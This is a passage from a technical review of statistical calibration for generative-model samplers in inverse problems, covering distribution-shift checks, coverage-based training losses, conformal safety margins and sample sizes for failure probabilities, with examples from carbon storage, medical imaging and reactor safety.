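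In the Gaussian example, the same change would increase the prior variance from 1 to $1+\tau^2$, so $\tau^2 = 3$ would restore the correct coverage. But choosing that value requires knowing how far the real fields depart from the prior. Roy and colleagues suggest setting $\tau$ from prior knowledge, by trial and error on test problems, or by estimating it from the data. They tested the approach on four maps with at most 400 unknowns, sampling each with 40 MCMC walks of 2 million steps, so it is unclear how well it would work on a field with 12,800 unknowns.

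A broad prior also makes the posterior harder for a network to learn from a fixed number of simulations, because most of them land far from it. Zivanovic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Phase Rapid Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Simulators*, measured this by training a classifier to distinguish a sampler's output from a reference posterior. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier does no better than chance. On a problem with two unknowns and a prior about 20,000 times larger than the posterior, the classifier almost always distinguished the output of two standard methods from the reference, even when the methods had 100,000 simulations.

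Their own method first uses the simulator's derivatives to find the relevant region, and kept the accuracy at about 70% or less. The comparison probably exaggerates its advantage, because one of the standard methods ran for two or three rounds of refinement instead of the usual ten. (In PosteriorBench, a wider training range likewise improved reconstructions but made the distribution of samples worse.)

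### Warning signs when no matching data exist

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a network was trained on and the cases it is used on. Conformal methods can adjust intervals to guarantee coverage, but they need calibration data that match the new conditions. Such data are often unavailable, so several groups have looked in the measurements for signs of a shift.

Sometimes a wrong prior is obvious because the inversion cannot fit the data at all. *Bayesian full waveform inversion with learned prior using deep convolutional autoencoder*, among other works, describes how this may happen when the rock differs greatly from the training examples.

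 The 2025 paper handles this by fine-tuning the network before sampling begins.

When objects differ more subtly from the prior's training data, the reconstructions can still fit the measurements well. Kim and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors*, reconstruct the same object several times from different random subsets of its measurements. If the prior suits the object, the reconstructions should agree. They trained a network on handwritten zeros and used it to reconstruct all ten digits from simulated X-ray scans. The reconstructions varied less for zeros than for the other digits, most clearly with only 11 viewing angles, when the prior matters most. This was a toy test, and unusually noisy data could trigger a false alarm.

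*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the data pull the posterior away from the prior. In the Gaussian example, the divergence equals $y^2/8$ plus a constant, so it is large when the reading is extreme. A guided sampler can estimate it by summing the squared sizes of the data corrections it makes during generation. Doing this separately for each block of the image can also show where the unexpected feature lies.

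Kheirandish and colleagues trained a diffusion model on healthy abdominal scans and added synthetic liver tumours to 100 test images. A randomly chosen scan with a tumour scored higher than a randomly chosen healthy one 78% of the time, compared with 60% when they used the divergence of the whole image. The method needs no examples of the new feature, but its block size and time window need tuning. They tuned these on artificial stars, and tuning on the tumours themselves would have raised the 78% to 87%. They acknowledge committing an "inverse crime" by using the same forward model to simulate the data and to reconstruct the images, which real measurements would not allow.

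For amortised samplers, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) describes a test that compresses real and simulated measurements into short summaries and compares the two sets by maximum mean discrepancy. The test can flag an individual data set that looks unlike the training simulations. All these methods can detect unusual data, but none gives a corrected failure probability.

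### What field data can check

In a posterior predictive check, engineers run the forward model on each sample, add simulated sensor noise, and see whether the real readings look typical of the results. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as one of the few diagnostics sensitive to errors in the simulator. A failed check could also mean that the sampler is inaccurate, so the result is easier to interpret after the sampler has passed tests on simulated cases. Even then, a failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out.

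The check is lenient because it uses the same readings to fit the ensemble and to judge it. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) avoids this "double use" by judging the ensemble on readings that were not used to fit it. The table shows the difference for the Gaussian example, giving the share of sites at which a reading falls outside its predicted 95% range.

| Check | Model correct | Real variance is 4 |
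|---|---|---|
| Reading against predictions from the prior | 5% | 22% |
| Reading against the ensemble fitted to it | 0.07% | 3% |
| New reading against the ensemble fitted to the old one | 5% | 11% |

The ordinary posterior check almost never flags a problem, even when the prior is wrong. The held-out check has the correct false-alarm rate. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) describes this property as general under standard conditions. Comparing the reading with the prior detects the most errors here, because the prior is the part that is wrong. But with one reading per site, every check misses most of the affected sites, so passing one is weak evidence that the model is right.

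In the two-well carbon storage problem, engineers could fit an ensemble to the injection well alone and use it to predict the 64 readings at the other well. This would test whether the prior has realistic lateral variation. But readings from one well are correlated, so they provide far fewer than 64 independent checks. The ensemble used for the decision would also be fitted to the second well, so this check would not test that ensemble.

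In *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2025) show how to split a measurement $y$ in two when only one is available. They draw artificial noise $w$ with the same variance as the sensor noise and form $y + w$ and $y - w$. For Gaussian noise, the errors in these two readings are independent, so one can be used to fit the ensemble and the other to test it. Each reading has twice the original noise variance, which makes the test less sensitive. The test also relies on the assumed noise level being right.

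Held-out readings from the same sensors share any systematic error with the readings used to fit the ensemble. In the earlier example where every sensor reads 0.5 too high, an ensemble fitted to 99 of them would predict the hundredth very well. A wrong rock-physics exponent could go undetected in the same way if engineers test seismic predictions only against more seismic data. A new well samples the rock and fluid directly, but only along a single line through the site, so it could miss a narrow channel a few metres to one side.

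Agreement with field data also does not settle which prior to use. Taufik and Alkhalifah inverted the same marine seismic recordings with two learned priors, one trained on random wave-speed maps and one on realistic maps. They judged the results by how well simulated waves matched the recordings. The gains over a method without a learned prior were smaller than in synthetic tests. Inversions with different priors can fit the recordings equally well but give different wave speeds for rock that the waves barely reach. Engineers could compute the failure probability under each prior, and a large difference would show that the estimate depends more on the prior than on the data.

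Later monitoring tests the whole chain of assumptions, including the flow simulator. Before each new survey, operators can record the range of pressures and gas positions that the ensemble predicts, then compare it with what they observe. This is much more informative than waiting for failures, because a year without failure is likely even at a site with a true annual risk of 5%. But monitoring only tests the model under conditions that have already occurred, so accurate predictions at moderate pressure do not establish that the model is right about when the rock will fracture.

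None of these checks can detect an error in a part of the field that has no effect on the measurements. For a linear forward model, Guo and colleagues called this unseen part $v$ and the rest $u$. The probability of the readings is

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid u)\,p(u)\,du,$$

which does not contain $v$. A prior that is badly wrong about $v$ therefore predicts exactly the same readings as a correct one, both at the sensors used for fitting and at any held-out sensors that depend only on $u$. Kim and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge this limit for their comparison of measurement subsets, and Sprunck and colleagues find that scores based on predicted readings are insensitive to such features. Sprunck and colleagues recommend comparing the two ensembles fitted to the split readings instead, but if both fill the unseen region from the same wrong prior, they can agree and still be wrong.

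In carbon storage, the missing feature could be a permeable channel beyond both wells. A new well or seismic survey in that area, or geological evidence from nearby sites, might reveal it. Monitoring at the existing wells might show nothing unusual until gas had entered the channel.

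## Correcting a miscalibrated ensemble

If coverage tests show that a sampler is overconfident, engineers can retrain its network, or keep it and add a margin to the numbers they compute from its samples. They usually fit both repairs to simulated cases, so the repairs can correct errors in the sampler but not errors in the prior or the forward model.

### Scoring finished samples during training

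The ordinary loss of a diffusion or flow model compares a predicted noise or velocity with the right one. It never involves a finished sample, so it does not penalise errors that build up over the sampling steps. A proper scoring rule can be applied to the finished samples. The usual choice is the energy score,

$$\mathrm{ES} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - x^*\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

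where $x^*$ is the true field and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent samples for the same measurements. Lower values are better. The first term falls as the samples get closer to the truth, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. On average, only the correct posterior achieves the lowest score. With a single unknown, the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). (Some papers halve both terms.)

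In the Gaussian example with posterior $N(y/2, 1/2)$, the average scores are as follows.

| Sampler | Stated standard deviation | Average energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 30% too narrow | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Overconfident | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| Ignores the data | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The score rises slowly near its minimum, so a spread that is 30% too narrow raises it by less than 3%. But the same error could give an estimated risk of 0.04% when the true risk is 1%.

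The logarithmic score penalises narrow spreads much more heavily than the energy score does, but it requires the sampler's density rather than only samples. It can also be harder to train with. In *Improved probabilistic regression using diffusion models* (2025), models trained with the logarithmic score to predict solutions of two physical equations did up to 20 times worse than models trained with the energy score. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (2026) describes scoring rules as common training losses, including for leading machine-learning weather models, and adds a second loss that penalises poor decisions based on the samples.

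For large fields, researchers often compute the CRPS in each cell and add up the results. This is quick, but any sampler with the right distribution in each cell gets the best possible score, even if it fails to reproduce how the cells of a barrier leak together. *EnScale* (2025), a generative model that adds local detail to coarse climate fields, therefore uses the energy score over all locations at once.

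### A loss built from coverage

Training may not reach the posterior even when the posterior minimizes the loss. Remy and colleagues point out that training uses a finite number of examples and may stop at a local minimum, and that the network may be unable to represent the posterior. They illustrate the local minimum problem with eight unknowns and four measurements, in an example deliberately built to trap the mean about two standard deviations from its correct value. There, the energy score hardly changes with the spread, so noisy training steps would do little to correct the spread.

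Their alternative turns the TARP test, which counts the samples in a ball that just reaches the truth, into a training loss. Let $s_i$ be the share of samples inside the ball for case $i$. For a correct sampler, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If $F(\alpha)$ is the fraction of $M$ cases with $s_i \le \alpha$, the departure from an even spread is

$$\int_0^1 \big(F(\alpha)-\alpha\big)^2 d\alpha = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^M s_i^2 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{k=1}^M (2k-1)\,s_{(k)} + \frac{1}{3},$$

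where $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest share.

Four cases with shares of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give 0.005, the lowest possible value for four cases. Shares of 0.02, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.98 give 0.064. An overconfident sampler tends to produce such extremes because its samples are tightly clustered, so they usually lie either all inside the ball or all outside it. Training moves each share towards the corresponding evenly spaced value. For example, 0.98 would move towards 0.875, which requires some samples to leave the ball.

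A count of samples has no useful gradient, so Remy and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve, as Li and colleagues did for failure counts. They hold the sampler's random noise fixed and compute how each finished sample depends on the network's weights. They calculate a separate loss for each of many rules for placing the reference points, which stops errors at different measurements from cancelling, and add the average of these losses to the ordinary loss.

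### Results on three imaging problems

The tests used the three overconfident imaging samplers from the section on coverage tests, whose Mira scores were 0.51 to 0.61 instead of about 0.667. One inferred the earlier state of a fluid from a later one, one inferred the structure of cell nuclei from scattered waves, and one reconstructed knee scans from a quarter of the usual data. Remy and colleagues trained each sampler for another 24,000 steps, with the ordinary loss alone or with one of three additions to it. The table shows how each addition changed the spread relative to the ordinary loss alone.

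| Problem | Energy score | CRPS by pixel | Coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | −7% | −7% | +15% |
| Scattered waves | −2% | −2% | +37% |
| Knee scans | +14% | +18% | +58% |

The coverage loss, unlike more ordinary training, brought all three samplers into the range of Mira scores expected from a correct sampler. On scattered waves, the Mira score was 0.68 with the coverage loss, 0.53 with the energy score, and 0.57 with the CRPS.

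On the fluid problem, all three additions brought the ensemble into the calibrated range. The two scoring rules improved the posterior mean by about 1 dB and slightly narrowed the spread, while the coverage loss widened the spread and left the mean about as accurate as before. If two samplers are equally well calibrated, the one with the narrower spread is more useful for a decision, so the scoring rules may have been the better fix for this problem.

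A Mira score in the right range is also limited evidence that a sampler is correct. Bias lowers the score and excess spread raises it, so a biased sampler with too wide a spread can score 2/3. Remy and colleagues also measured the average gap between actual and stated coverage, which is 0 for a correct sampler and at most 0.5. After training with the coverage loss, the gap was 0.11 on the fluid problem but still 0.28 on the scattered-wave problem, compared with 0.17 and 0.35 for the best scoring rule.

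For scattered waves, image quality also suggests that the spread of the samples was still too narrow after retraining. The mean of 32 samples from a correct sampler should score about 2.9 dB higher than a single sample, but the gap was only 1.8 dB.

On the knee scans, adding the energy score gave the smallest coverage gap, but the sampler's Mira score still indicated overconfidence. The coverage loss was the only addition that brought the Mira score into the calibrated range, and it made the posterior mean 0.8 dB worse.

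The comparison may also favour the coverage loss. Remy and colleagues used the fluid problem to choose the weight of each addition, then reused that weight on the other two problems. The coverage loss has no units, so its weight should transfer fairly well, whereas the energy score depends on the size and scale of the field.

The proof that only the true posterior minimises the coverage loss also has a gap. It requires the posterior to have a density, so it does not cover the fluid and knee data, which contained no noise. For the knee scans, Remy and colleagues restored the guarantee by measuring distances only in the part of the image that the data leave undetermined, but no such fix was available for the fluid.

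### Calibration at one number of steps

The samplers took 20 steps per sample during retraining. Remy and colleagues then tested them at 100 and 500 steps. The fluid and scattering samplers stayed in the calibrated range, but the knee sampler did not. It also scored worse than the version without the coverage loss, which had improved with more steps.

This probably happened because the network had learned to offset errors specific to a 20-step solver. The Gaussian flow in the first section showed that a solver with few steps can make the spread too narrow even when the velocity field is exact. More steps normally make a sampler more accurate, but here they removed the error that the network had learned to cancel. Engineers should therefore run coverage tests with the number of steps they will use for the decision, and repeat the tests if that number changes.

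Retraining with more sampling steps is possible, but the computation grows in proportion. Even with 20 sampling steps, each training step took 18 to 33 times as long as in ordinary training, because it had to generate whole ensembles and backpropagate through the sampler. A guided sampler would also need gradients through its forward model. Remy and colleagues expect their approach to extend to guided samplers but did not test this.

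### Adding a safety margin afterwards

Conformal prediction leaves the network alone and uses its past errors to set a margin. In split conformal prediction, engineers set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in training. For a limit on peak pressure, the method works as follows:

1. For each case, simulate the planned action on the true field to get the true peak pressure $Q_i^*$.
2. Simulate it on the ensemble as well, and take a high quantile $u_i$ of the results, such as the 90% quantile.
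3. Compute the shortfall $d_i = Q_i^* - u_i$, which is positive when the true pressure exceeds the quantile.
4. Sort the shortfalls and add the $k$-th smallest, $d_{(k)}$, to the quantile $u_0$ for the real site.

The guarantee requires the real site and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The real site's unknown shortfall is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the sorted list. It is no larger than $d_{(k)}$ with probability at least $k/(n+1)$. Choosing $k = \lceil \alpha(n+1)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up, gives

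$$P\big(Q_0^* \le u_0 + d_{(k)}\big) \ge \alpha.$$

For example, consider 19 calibration cases whose three largest shortfalls are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3 MPa, and an ensemble for the real site with a 90% quantile of 28.9 MPa. A 90% bound adds the 18th smallest shortfall, 0.7 MPa, to this quantile. The bound is 29.6 MPa, so the plan meets a limit of 30 MPa. A 95% bound adds the largest shortfall instead and comes to 30.2 MPa, so the plan fails. A 99% bound would require a 20th shortfall, so it can't be computed from these cases. That level requires at least 99 cases.

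The bound is valid even for a poor sampler, because larger errors lead to a larger margin. In the earlier example, where the peak pressure has a standard deviation of 1.3 MPa, a sampler whose spread is 30% too narrow would put the 99% quantile 0.9 MPa too low. With many calibration cases, the margin would approach 0.9 MPa and correct this error. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes calibration as choosing a safety margin from errors on held-out data.

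However, the guarantee covers all sites together, including those where the plan does not pass. A 99% bound allows at most 1% of all sites to exceed it. If the plan passes at only one site in ten, the sites that exceed the bound could all be among those that pass, so up to 10% of the passing sites could exceed it.

### Measuring until the interval is narrow enough

A narrow interval can also tell an operator when to stop collecting data. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, tried this on simulated knee scans. Their quantity of interest was the output of a classifier that estimates the probability of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The interval has to contain the output that the classifier would give for the fully measured image. (The classifier may still be wrong about the tear.)

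The scanner first collects one-sixteenth of the full data. A sampler generates 32 possible images, the classifier runs on each, and conformal prediction turns the outputs into a 99% interval. If the interval is wider than 0.1, the scanner collects more data, up to an eighth, then a quarter, a half and finally everything.

Wen and colleagues compared three ways of setting the interval. The simplest, which works from a single reconstruction and adds the same margin for every patient, always needed half the data. Scaling the margin by the standard deviation of the 32 outputs cut the average to about a fifth of the data, and adjusting their quantiles cut it to about a seventh. Coverage was close to 99% with all three methods, though the test used only eight scan volumes. The ensemble was useful here even without correct calibration, because its spread showed which patients needed more data.

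The stopping rule introduced a flaw, which the same group addressed a year later in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025). They explain that the original guarantee holds for each round of measurement but not for the whole procedure. The rule accepts the first interval that is narrow enough, and an interval may be narrow because the sampler is overconfident about that patient. In their tests, the accepted intervals had lower coverage than stated.

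The solution is to calibrate all the rounds together. For each round, the method converts the error into a rank between 0 and 1 among a separate set of tuning cases. It then takes the highest rank across the rounds and calibrates that number. With the chosen probability, every round's interval contains the true value, so the guarantee holds for whichever one the scanner accepts. This restored the stated coverage, but the scans needed more data on average.

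The same calculation works for several quantities at once. In a test with five knee conditions and a target of 90%, all five intervals were correct at once 90.0% of the time. An older method that treats the errors as independent gave 93.4%, with wider intervals than necessary. A storage operator could use joint calibration to bound peak pressure, the extent of the gas and the stress on a fault together. The operator could also include several proposed injection rates in the calibration, so that the bound would still hold after the highest passing rate is chosen.

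### The guarantee is an average

Conformal prediction corrects coverage only on average over measurements, so it can miss the same errors as a marginal coverage test. The earlier sampler that draws from $N(y/4,\ 0.625)$ instead of the correct $N(y/2,\ 0.5)$ already has the right average coverage, so with many calibration cases the conformal margin would be close to zero. But after a measurement of $y=3$, the sampler's 95% upper bound is 2.05, and the true value exceeds that bound 22% of the time.

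A partial solution is to calibrate on similar cases. *CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) uses a regression tree to split simulated measurements into groups with similar errors, then takes the margin from the group that contains the real measurements. In the Gaussian example, a group with measurements near 3 would raise the bound by about 0.6. The guarantee holds within each group, and it approaches the coverage for a single set of measurements only as the number of calibration cases grows.

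A second version needs no groups. It replaces each case's error score with the share of the sampler's own draws that score lower. Both versions work with samplers that have no computable density, and both can calibrate a quantity of interest instead of the whole field.

Cabezas and colleagues tested their methods on ten small problems with known posteriors, using 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. With normalizing flows, their methods had more accurate coverage for individual measurements than the existing methods on eight of the ten. With only 2,000 simulations in total, the tree did about as well as a single margin for all cases. The shortage is worse for rare failures, because a 99% bound needs at least 99 cases in every group.

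The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky set can give poor coverage. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. Under this distribution, a bound with nominal 99% coverage, calibrated on 99 cases, has a 14% chance of failing more than 2% of the time.

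More calibration cases solve this problem. If engineers use the largest shortfall from $n$ cases, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds $\varepsilon$ is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 299 cases, they can be 95% confident that the bound misses no more than 1% of the time, although this rate is still an average over sites.

### Where the known truths come from

Calibration requires cases that resemble the real one and whose true answers are known. Hospitals can get them by making some full scans, but nobody has a complete map of the rock at any storage site. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to keep control systems safe, states that its method works only where such data are available in advance.

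Simulated truths are easy to produce, but calibrating on them gives a guarantee under the simulator's prior and physics, as Cabezas and colleagues state for their own method. In the earlier example where the real variance is 4 instead of 1, calibrating on simulated fields with variance 1 would barely widen the 95% interval, which would still contain the truth at only 78% of real sites. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that some conformal methods fail catastrophically under even slight departures from exchangeability.

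Engineers can reduce this risk by calibrating separately under several plausible priors and rock-physics models, then using the largest margin, so that the bound holds under each of them. In the example, calibrating on fields with variance 4 would raise the one-sided 95% bound by 0.68. The guarantee is lost if the real rock resembles none of the assumed models. Earlier surveys at the same site are not a full substitute, because the gas keeps spreading and the cases are no longer exchangeable.

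### Correcting the samples as well as the bound

A conformal margin leaves the samples unchanged. A margin calibrated for peak pressure, for example, does not help an operator predict whether gas will cross a fault. This may not matter when the decision depends on one fixed limit, but reusing the ensemble for new questions requires better samples.

Retraining is one way to get them. Bretherton, Bon and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration*, develop another, which corrects the samples without changing the sampler. The basic version applies

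$$f(x) = B(x - m) + m + b$$

to each sample $x$, where $m$ is the ensemble mean, the matrix $B$ stretches the ensemble and $b$ shifts it. The method chooses $B$ and $b$ to give the best average energy score on simulated cases. For the overconfident Gaussian sampler, stretching by a factor of 7.1 recovers the posterior exactly.

The simulated cases usually come from a widened version of the ensemble for the real measurements, so the correction concentrates on fields that are plausible at that site. If the cases covered the whole prior, a single stretch and shift would leave the $N(y/4,\ 0.625)$ sampler unchanged, because its error depends on the measurement. Bretherton and colleagues therefore add a version whose correction varies with the location of the sample. Another version applies several corrections in sequence, for ensembles that barely overlap with the truth.

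They tested the new versions on two simulated examples. Correcting a whole field would be much harder. With 12,800 unknowns, $B$ would have about 164 million entries, far too many to estimate from a modest number of simulations. Stretching can also create physically impossible rock. For example, if a site contains only two rock types, moving each cell's permeability away from its average produces values that belong to neither. It would be more practical to correct a few quantities of interest together, such as the pressures at several points along a fault.

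## How many samples a failure probability needs

Even a correct sampler produces finite ensembles, so two ensembles for the same measurements will give somewhat different estimates. The size of this sampling error depends on what the engineer computes from the samples. A dozen samples can be enough for a posterior mean, while a small failure probability can take tens of thousands.

### Means, quantiles and failure counts

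Let the quantity of interest have a posterior standard deviation of $s$. The variances of independent samples add, so the average of $N$ samples has a variance of $s^2/N$ and a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt N}.$$

Tsao, Chaney and Veveakis (2026), in *Learning Interpretable PDE Representations for Generative Reconstructions with Structured Sparsity*, use this formula to choose an ensemble size. Their diffusion model reconstructs physical fields from sparse, noisy readings and reports the ensemble mean. They set a tolerance of 0.02 for the sampling error of that mean and found that 12 samples met it. They also give a version that does not depend on units, which requires at least $1/\eta^2$ samples to keep the standard error below a fraction $\eta$ of the posterior standard deviation. For 12 samples, $\eta$ is 0.29.

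That sounds loose, but the true field itself typically lies about one posterior standard deviation from the posterior mean. Using 12 samples instead of infinitely many adds one-twelfth to the expected squared error, which raises the typical error by only 4%. (The formula assumes independent posterior samples. The model starts all the samples for a case from perturbed copies of one initial estimate, so it may not meet that assumption.)

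The same 12 samples carry little information about a rare failure. If none of them fails, the true risk could still be 22%, because at that risk all 12 would survive about 5% of the time.

For a quantile, start with the number of samples below the true $\alpha$-quantile $q_\alpha$. Each sample falls below it with probability $\alpha$, so the share that does has a standard error of $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/N}$. Dividing by the probability density $f$ at the quantile converts this error in probability into an error in pressure:

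$$\mathrm{SE}(q_\alpha) \approx \frac{1}{f(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N}}.$$

The density is low in the tail, so extreme quantiles have large errors. For a Gaussian, the standard error is $2.1\,s/\sqrt N$ at the 95% quantile and $3.7\,s/\sqrt N$ at the 99% quantile.

Each sample fails with probability $p$, so the failure probability estimated from $N$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. The next table gives all of these errors for the earlier example, in which the peak pressure has a standard deviation of 1.3 MPa and about a 1% probability of exceeding the limit.

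| Standard error of | 128 samples | 1,024 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.11 MPa | 0.04 MPa | 0.01 MPa |
| 95% quantile | 0.24 MPa | 0.09 MPa | 0.03 MPa |
| 99% quantile | 0.43 MPa | 0.15 MPa | 0.05 MPa |
| Failure probability of 1% | 0.88 points | 0.31 points | 0.10 points |

With 128 samples, the error in the failure probability is almost as large as the probability itself. Dividing the standard error by $p$ gives the relative error,

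$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}},$$

which is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. At a risk of 1%, that means 9,900 samples, and the 95% range would still run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions with Tensor Trains*, apply the formula to a risk of one in 100,000 and get about 10 million samples, which is prohibitive when each one needs a structural simulation.

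### Exact intervals for a small count

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is reliable only when the ensemble contains many failures. An ensemble with no failures gives an estimate of zero and a standard error of zero, so the interval has zero width and excludes any nonzero risk. If the true risk is 1%, ensembles of 128 samples contain no failures 28% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval misses the true risk at least 28% of the time.

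The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly. Suppose $k$ of $N$ samples fail. The upper limit $p_U$ is the risk at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit $p_L$ is the risk at which $k$ or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. For one failure in 128 samples, the two conditions are

$$(1-p_U)^{128} + 128\,p_U(1-p_U)^{127} = 0.025, \qquad 1-(1-p_L)^{128} = 0.025.$$

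The solutions are about 0.02% and 4.3%, which differ by a factor of more than 200. The usual approximate formula would give −0.7% to 2.3%. The choice of method hardly matters for larger failure counts. With 43 failures in 128, the exact and approximate intervals differ by less than one percentage point at either end.

An exact interval contains the true risk at least 95% of the time, and often more, because counts can only be whole numbers.

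### Showing that a risk is below a limit

An operator may only need to know that the risk is below the limit, which takes far fewer samples than measuring it. If the true risk were $p$, all $N$ samples would survive with probability $(1-p)^N$. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below $p$, choose $N$ so that this probability is at most 5%:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

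If 299 samples contain no failures, the failure probability is below 1% with 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 97.5% takes 368 samples. The same calculation works for a rule that allows a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 368 |
| 1 | 473 | 555 |
| 2 | 628 | 720 |

The operator has to choose the row before looking at the results. Suppose the operator draws 299 samples and, if exactly one fails, draws another 174 to try to pass under the second row. With a true risk of exactly 1%, the operator would approve the plan 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

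The zero-failure rule is also hard to pass. A plan with a true risk of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass with 368 samples only 16% of the time. With 2,000 samples, the operator could allow 11 failures at the same confidence, and the plan would pass about 70% of the time. Extra samples therefore let an operator inject closer to the true limit without raising the chance of approving a plan that exceeds the risk limit.

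### The 59-run rule

The same reasoning gives a limit on a quantity instead of a probability. The highest result from $N$ samples lies below the true 95% quantile only if all $N$ results do, which happens with probability $0.95^N$. For $N = 59$ this is just under 5%, so the highest of 59 results is at or above the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. Engineers call this highest result a 95/95 tolerance limit. The rule holds for any continuous distribution and any number of unknowns. It comes from theory that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

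Nuclear engineers use random sampling to analyse accidents in which a reactor loses its coolant. Since 1988, US regulations have allowed realistic simulations, provided that the analysis accounts for uncertainty and shows a high probability of meeting the safety criteria. One criterion is that the metal cladding around the fuel stays below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.157, *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), accepts 95% as a high enough probability. An analyst can run the accident simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and compare the highest cladding temperature with the limit.

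The highest of 59 results varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. On average it sits at about the 98th percentile, so the rule often rejects acceptable designs. A design with a true risk of 1%, well below the 5% limit, still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs. The second highest of 93 results gives the same guarantee and varies less.

For a storage site, the rule applies directly to injection rates. The digital twin that Gahlot and colleagues tested computes a critical rate for each sample, above which that sample would fracture. If the operator injects just below the lowest of 368 critical rates, the posterior failure probability is below 1% with 97.5% confidence. This bound holds even though the same samples are used to choose the rate, so the operator doesn't need a second ensemble. With 128 samples, the bound rises to 2.8% at the same confidence.

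### Recalculating the storage study's limit

Gahlot and colleagues used 128 samples and aimed for a fracture probability below 1% with 97.5% confidence. This is too few, because even zero failures would leave an upper limit of 2.8%. They found one failure at the reduced rate, which raises the limit to 4.3%.

The 1% figure comes from applying the usual interval to the smoothed curve instead of a count. The upper edge of that interval reaches 1% only where the curve is at 0.21%, or about a quarter of one sample out of 128. The lower edge there is −0.6%, a sign that the formula does not work for so small a risk. A count of 128 samples cannot give a value between zero and 1/128, so the 0.21% must come from the smoothing.

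Smoothing has an advantage over counting because it uses the critical rates, which show how close each sample came to fracturing as well as whether it did. If the critical rates followed a Gaussian distribution, the group could fit its mean and standard deviation to all 128 values and read the risk from the fitted curve. At a true risk of 1%, this would reduce the standard error from 0.88 to 0.45 percentage points, which would otherwise take nearly four times as many samples. At 0.1%, the same improvement in precision from counting alone would take 15 times as many.

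Kernel smoothing makes a weaker assumption than a Gaussian fit and gains less from it. It replaces each critical rate with a small bump, so only samples within a few bump widths affect the curve at a given point. Below the lowest critical rates, the curve has the shape of the bumps. If the true distribution is Gaussian, smoothing overestimates small risks. For 128 samples, a common rule of thumb makes each bump's standard deviation 0.4 times that of the data, which widens the whole distribution by 8%. Where the smoothed curve is at 0.21%, the true risk would be about 0.1%.

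The assumption fails if a separate group of fields fractures at much lower rates, for example because faults seal off the rock around the well and pressure builds up quickly. If such fields make up 2% of the posterior, an ensemble of 128 has a 7.5% chance of containing none of them, and the smoothed curve would then put the risk at those lower rates close to zero. The exact limit of 2.8% for zero failures allows for such a group, but the smoothed limit of 1% does not.

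The single failure is also hard to reconcile with the curve. A sample that fractures at the chosen rate should have a critical rate below it. At least half of its bump would then lie to the left of the chosen rate, and that half alone would add 0.39% to the curve and put the upper edge at about 1.5%. Gahlot and colleagues acknowledge that the optimised rates only approximate the rates at which the samples fracture, which may explain the mismatch. Where the whole estimate depends on a fraction of a sample, such small errors can determine whether a plan meets its target.

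### When samples depend on one another

All of these formulas assume independent samples. Samples from a diffusion or flow model meet this condition when each starts from its own random noise, but successive steps of an MCMC walk resemble each other. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between results $k$ steps apart, the average of $N$ steps is only as precise as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k\ge1}\rho_k}$$

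independent samples. This number is the effective sample size, and it takes the place of $N$ in the formula for the standard error.

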